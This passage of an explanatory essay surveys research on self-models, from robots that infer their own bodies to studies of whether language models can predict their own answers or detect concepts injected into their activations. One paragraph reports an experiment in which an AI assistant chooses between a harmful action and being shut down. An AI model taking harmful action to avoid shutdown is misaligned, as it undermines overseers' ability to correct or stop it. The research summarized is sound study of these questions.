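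Leela's representations of future moves pass that test, since those moves belong to positions that haven't occurred. The evidence that these representations can be wrong is weaker. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, because otherwise they wouldn't have known which line to look for, so they learned little about what Leela represents when its look-ahead goes wrong. The clear errors are those that researchers create by copying in activations from another position.

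MuZero passes the tests for use and for imagined targets by design, because its search chooses moves by running the model on positions that no one has reached. It is weakest on correspondence, which becomes less reliable as play becomes less familiar.

The third move that Leela represents is part of a good line of play rather than a prediction of its own behaviour, even though Leela itself would have to make that move. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, Leela represented a winning line but didn't play the line's first move. The shallower search inside an ordinary chess program also represents good play, and like Leela, the program only sometimes plays what it represents.

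## Experiments on self-models

Robots are convenient for research on self-models because anyone can measure a robot's body. If a robot's self-model lists a leg as 12 centimetres long and the leg measures 10, the self-model is off by 2 centimetres. Language models also produce statements about themselves, but researchers cannot check these by direct measurement and have had to design less direct tests.

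### A robot that worked out its own shape

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that had to find out how its own parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and could sense how its body tilted. Its program could simulate bodies made of eight limbs in any flat arrangement, and it repeated this cycle:

- The robot makes a movement, the first one at random, and records how its body tilts.
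- The program searches for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way, and keeps 15 candidates.
- It looks for a movement on which the candidates disagree as much as possible, and the robot makes that movement next.

Suppose some candidates have a long front leg and others a short one. Raising a back leg might tilt them all equally, but pushing down with the front leg would tilt them by different amounts and show which ones are wrong. After 16 movements, the program used the best candidate to simulate different ways of walking.

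Bongard and colleagues' program found the right body plan for their robot in 13 of 30 runs. Two versions that chose the robot's movements at random found it in 7 and 8. With so few runs, some of that difference could be luck. The robot couldn't compare its model with its body directly, but candidate models tended to agree more when their errors were smaller. The researchers therefore used the model from the run with the most agreement. Gaits planned with it moved the real robot forward, though not exactly as far as predicted, while random movements showed no forward trend.

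The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program kept the body plan and re-estimated the limb sizes. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimetres long, and the estimates were off by 2.17 centimetres on average, compared with 5.60 and 4.55 for the random versions. The robot used the revised model to plan a different gait and kept moving forward.

### Models of a whole arm

Lipson's group later replaced the simulated skeleton with a neural network. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that receives the angles of an arm's four joints and a point in space, and estimates how far that point is from the arm's surface. A planner can query many points to check whether the arm would hit a box, without moving the arm. The network learned from thousands of random poses recorded by five depth cameras and was accurate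 to about 1% of the workspace.

In one simulated test, the arm had to touch a ball without hitting an obstacle. The planner found 95 routes that the self-model classed as safe, and 92 of them were safe. Learning the shape of the whole arm also helped with predicting the position of its tip. A network that built on the self-model predicted this to within about 0.5 centimetres, while one trained only on that task was off by 1.3 centimetres.

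The self-model could also help diagnose faults. Chen and colleagues unplugged a motor so that one joint stayed at 90 degrees. The program then searched for the joint angles that would produce the shape seen in a single scan of the arm. It kept finding about 90 degrees for that joint, whatever the command, which suggested a broken motor. When the researchers instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the arm's shape must have changed. The self-model adapted to the change after about eight minutes of training on 50 new examples.

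In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used only one ordinary camera to build a robot arm's self-model, and the arm relearned its shape after they bent one of its links. They list as a limitation that they could judge the self-model only by comparing its predicted images with the camera's.

A self-model can show what a robot looks like and still predict poorly where its arm will go. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two self-models of a simulated arm that differed only in their joint axes, the lines around which the joints turn. Their images were almost equally accurate. Squared pixel error differed by about 13%, and changing the background from white to black reversed which model had the lower error. Yet one model predicted the position of the arm's tip with an average error of 2.49 millimetres, and the other with an average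 error of 34.19 millimetres.

Calculations within the self-model don't reveal the problem either. With both models, the planner found joint angles that should have put the tip within about 0.03 millimetres of the target. When the arm carried out the commands, it missed by 2.28 millimetres with the better model and 7.64 with the worse one.

Chen and Tan's learned model predicted a real arm's positions with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated standard model. But on the 12 targets that the arm could reach with either model, it missed by 6.0 millimetres with the learned model and 4.8 with the standard one, so the better predictions didn't make its reaching more accurate.

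### Why the robots pass more clearly than the chess program

The robots do better when their self-models are right, whereas the program in the chess example did badly when its forecast of its own mistake came true. Chen and Tan changed the joint axes in the self-model without changing the arm, and the arm's error grew on all 200 targets. The arm's success therefore depends on how well the self-model matches the body.

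The other tests are just as easy to apply. Lengths in the self-model correspond to lengths in the body, and any mismatch can be measured in centimetres. When the leg broke, the old model no longer matched the body, and the robot's sensors could detect the error. The program also used the model to try out gaits that the robot had never performed.

However, these self-models cover only the robot's body and leave out the program that learns and plans, so the critic in the LessWrong thread could repeat the objection that a body isn't a self. The robot also doesn't have to recognize the modeled body as its own, because engineers connect the model to its joints and motors. The same model would fit another identical arm.

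### What a language model might know about itself

Language models learn from text that includes many statements about language models. If a chatbot answers that it is a neural network and that it sometimes invents facts, it may be repeating what people have written about chatbots.

Self-knowledge, self-location and introspection are easy to confuse. A system has self-knowledge if it has accurate information about the system it happens to be. It has self-location if it treats this information as being about itself. It can introspect if it gets some of the information directly, without inferring it from documents or its own behaviour.

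Suppose a network's training text says that a chatbot called Heron should answer a certain client in French. The network can then answer questions about Heron. If it is Heron and recognizes this, it will also start answering that client in French. Otherwise, its knowledge of the rule is correct but doesn't affect how it answers the client. The network hasn't introspected in either case, because it learned the rule from a document.

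Correct answers about oneself can also come from different sources. People who predict that coffee will keep them awake may be relying on a record of their own bad nights, which is a small model of themselves. Or they may know how coffee affects people in general and assume it affects them the same way. People who report being thirsty need neither kind of model, because they are reporting a signal they feel.

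### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. A typical question was what the second character of the network's answer would be if someone asked it to continue a certain sentence. The network had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers trained Llama 70B, a network from Meta, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, and repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. The table shows how often the models' predictions were right on sets of questions not used in training.

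| Network whose behaviour was the target | Predicting itself | Prediction by the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each network predicted itself better than the other network did, so a difference in capability alone can't explain the results. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. GPT-3.5, an older network, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself. Before this training, networks predicted themselves with about the same accuracy as always guessing the most common answer.

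The networks also had some information about how likely their answers were. Suppose a network asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked to predict the second letter of its answer, it should give "a" a 70% chance. On a similar task, training Llama on its own behavior reduced its average error in these probabilities from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, although the training examples included only its most likely answers.

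Binder and colleagues suggest that a network simulates its answer internally and then works out the property in question. This idea fits the finding that the networks couldn't predict features of long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write, since a story is probably too long to simulate in a single pass.

Second, the researchers gave GPT-4o new habits by training it on 1,000 answers from another network, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about how GPT-4o would behave. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. A trial run would explain this shift because it uses the network's current habits, while a stored record would still describe the old ones.

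If this explanation is right, the network does something like a chess program calling itself. But the network's task is to forecast its own output, so its answer is right only if the trial run matches what the network would do. The trial run is therefore a model of the network's behaviour, even though the network may have no description of how it works.

Other correct self-predictions seem to need only a general model of how language models tend to react. For example, language models sometimes abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted whether it would do this with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy.

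*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) identifies a problem with the comparison between networks. Two networks with different training differ in many ways, so one may predict itself better than the other predicts it just because it is more like itself than the other is. An exact copy of Llama would predict Llama as well as Llama does, but nobody would say the copy was introspecting on the original.

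That study compared networks' explicit judgements about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, with the probabilities they gave those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, a network's judgements matched its own probabilities no more closely than they matched other networks' probabilities. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that leading networks have privileged access to their own ways of choosing answers, although success didn't carry over straightforwardly from one task or network to another.

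### Habits that nobody described

Researchers can also train a network to behave in a new way and then ask it about that behavior. In one experiment, networks trained to write insecure code could describe their code as insecure. Plunkett and colleagues trained networks to give different features particular weights when making decisions. The networks reported these weights accurately, although the weights were chosen at random and no training text could have listed them.

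This is self-knowledge that doesn't come from repeating what people have written. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the reports about weights may still rely on stored knowledge, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. A network could have learned a fact about itself during training and now retrieve it, as a robot looks up the length of its arm. Such a record could be a self-model, since the relative sizes of the reported weights match those of the weights that guide the decisions. To find out whether the network also uses the record to decide, someone would have to change the record and see whether the decisions change.

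### Acting on confidence

When asked how confident it is, a network may imitate the way people talk about confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) instead adapts methods from research on animals, which can't give verbal reports. In the Delegate Game, a network and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions each, and the network learns how often the teammate was right. The network can then answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right answers for the team as possible, so a good player gives the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself.

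The network could do this by passing on anything that looks difficult. Ackerman therefore measured how closely its choices followed its own uncertainty after allowing for how hard each question appeared. Across 17 networks, the correlation was at most about 0.5, so a network's uncertainty explained at most about a quarter of the remaining variation in its choices. The networks relied heavily on how hard the questions looked. Some did well on one set of questions and badly on another.

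The rest of the result is evidence that the network reads out an internal signal. A network can skip questions when such a signal is weak without having a model of itself, just as a driver can stop for petrol when a warning light comes on without knowing how the engine works. Skipping questions that look hard is even less specific to the network, since those questions are often hard for other networks too.

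Ackerman's Second Chance Game comes closer to testing for a model. Ackerman told a network that its previous answer to a multiple-choice or short-answer question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and it had to choose a different one. If the network could work out exactly what its previous answer was, it would always change it. Repeating a question may change the reply anyway, so for comparison Ackerman also told networks that their answer had been lost.

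A network could also avoid its old answer by picking at random or picking something implausible, but then it wouldn't pick its own second choice more often than chance. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed a pattern on both sets of questions that these simpler strategies couldn't explain. The effect was modest, and the networks that did well at this game were not always those that did well at delegating.

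Even a network that succeeds may only be finding the answer it currently favours and rejecting it. That would be another trial run, used this time to reconstruct its past answer. A useful check would be to tell the network that someone else gave the wrong answer. If it rejected its own favoured answer just as often, it would be treating that answer as the one anyone would give.

### Planting a concept

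*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude networks could detect changes made to their activity. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude, recorded the networks' activity when someone asked about a word such as "dust", then subtracted their average activity for other words. The difference represents the concept of dust. Lindsey told a network that a researcher might plant a thought in it, added this pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

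A trial counted as a success only if the network reported a planted thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise it might have inferred the planted thought from seeing the word in its own reply. With the concept planted at the most effective layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, the newest network in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time. The released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. Networks without the later training that turns them into assistants gave many, and none succeeded more often than it gave false alarms.

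The network failed in several ways. After one injection of "ocean", it replied that it detected nothing but that the ocean remained calm. Stronger patterns made replies incoherent. When Lindsey asked only whether the network was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, "yes" answers rose from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the network had detected the concept.

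Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open networks, Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B. These are their results at the most favourable layers:

| Network | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

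Finding no false alarms in 30 trials doesn't show that the rate is near zero, because a network with a true rate of nearly 10% would produce that result about one time in 20. Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen absurd questions while a concept was injected. At one setting, its answer in 29% of trials was that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than either of these at the same setting, but at many layers it was just as likely to report that some other network had received an injection.

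When Qwen named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the planted concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled the right answers. Putting the right word into the conversation beforehand also helped the networks name the concept much more than it helped them detect that one had been planted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the networks detect something unusual and then guess what it is. They think most correct names occur because planting a concept makes a network more likely to talk about it.

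### An alarm or a model?

Singh and colleagues doubt that the networks detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they didn't change the networks' activity but began the prompt with an instruction to be obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classed these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, the networks still couldn't reliably tell these trials from injections.

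The networks may still have some information about their own states. A strange prompt also changes a network's activity, so the network may correctly detect that its state is unusual but misidentify the cause. Likewise, people with a racing heart can be unsure whether the cause is fear or coffee. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without being able to identify their causes.

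Their more general objection is that responding to an internal state is not the same as representing it. A network that classifies film reviews uses its own activity, but nobody calls that introspection. An engineer could also write a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activity exceeds a certain size. The rule would be accurate and would have access that no outsider has, but it would only be responding to the activity, without representing it.

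They found a simpler problem with another type of experiment, in which networks learn to predict labels that researchers have derived from the networks' own activity. Small classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels as well or better. When they used labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the networks' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the most common label. These experiments therefore don't even establish that the networks have privileged access.

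Lindsey's experiment does, since the planted concept isn't in the text. But Lindsey acknowledges that it gives no direct evidence that the network represents its own state internally, rather than that state directly affecting the reply. The detection results so far fit an alarm at least as well as a model.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted a concept while a network processed earlier text, removed it, and then asked the network whether a concept had been planted. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. After the researchers added an explanation of how a network might have access to its earlier states, the network detected 39.9% of injections, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A network can therefore hold information about its past states that it doesn't report when simply asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*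 (2026) suggests that this happens partly because the mechanisms for introspection conflict with those for refusing requests in many current networks.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked networks to report the position of an injection. A single detector that only signals an injection couldn't do this, but a separate detector at each position could. For one set of concepts, Qwen3-4B gave the right position 48.3% of the time. Removing its most important component reduced this to 25.1%, and removing two reduced it to 10.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing ten components only reduced accuracy from 69.3% to 55.4%, so the ability seems to depend on a few components in some networks and on many in others.

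Researchers can also train networks to report weaker signals that arise in their normal operation. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect anomalies also help with these reports. The paper does not settle whether networks without this training have privileged access to their own states.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is better evidence for a self-model. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, as if Claude had written it. When asked, Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the concept of bread to Claude's internal activity from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on a record of its own earlier state, and falsifying that record made the answer false. The network may only have checked how likely its earlier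 activity had made that word. That would be a very small self-model, but the network used the result to distinguish its own words from someone else's.

### Self-descriptions that make themselves true

A network's description of itself can also affect what it does. The forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes an experiment in which an AI assistant must choose between taking a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the prompt's account of the assistant's nature affected its choice about as much as changing its assigned goal.

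So the network uses the description and, in the sense defined above, locates itself in it. But this is weak evidence that the description represents anything that was already there, because the network can make a description true by following it, like the lamp that turns on when it receives the message "on". For example, a network will talk like a pirate if a prompt tells it that it is one. When a description becomes true this way, the match between the description and the network's behavior shows only that the network follows instructions.

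According to the post, language models will come to model themselves anyway, because they have to anticipate what users expect of them. A chess player who notices that the opponent has missed a hanging piece may move quickly to avoid drawing attention to it, which requires some idea of how the player looks to the opponent. This is a reason to expect self-models in networks that deal with people, but a network could also manage with a general model of how people see chatbots.

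To tell a self-model from a role, researchers can change a network's behaviour without giving it a new description of itself. The training on insecure code did this, and the networks' descriptions of their code changed to match. A prompt that assigns an identity changes the description first and the behaviour afterwards.
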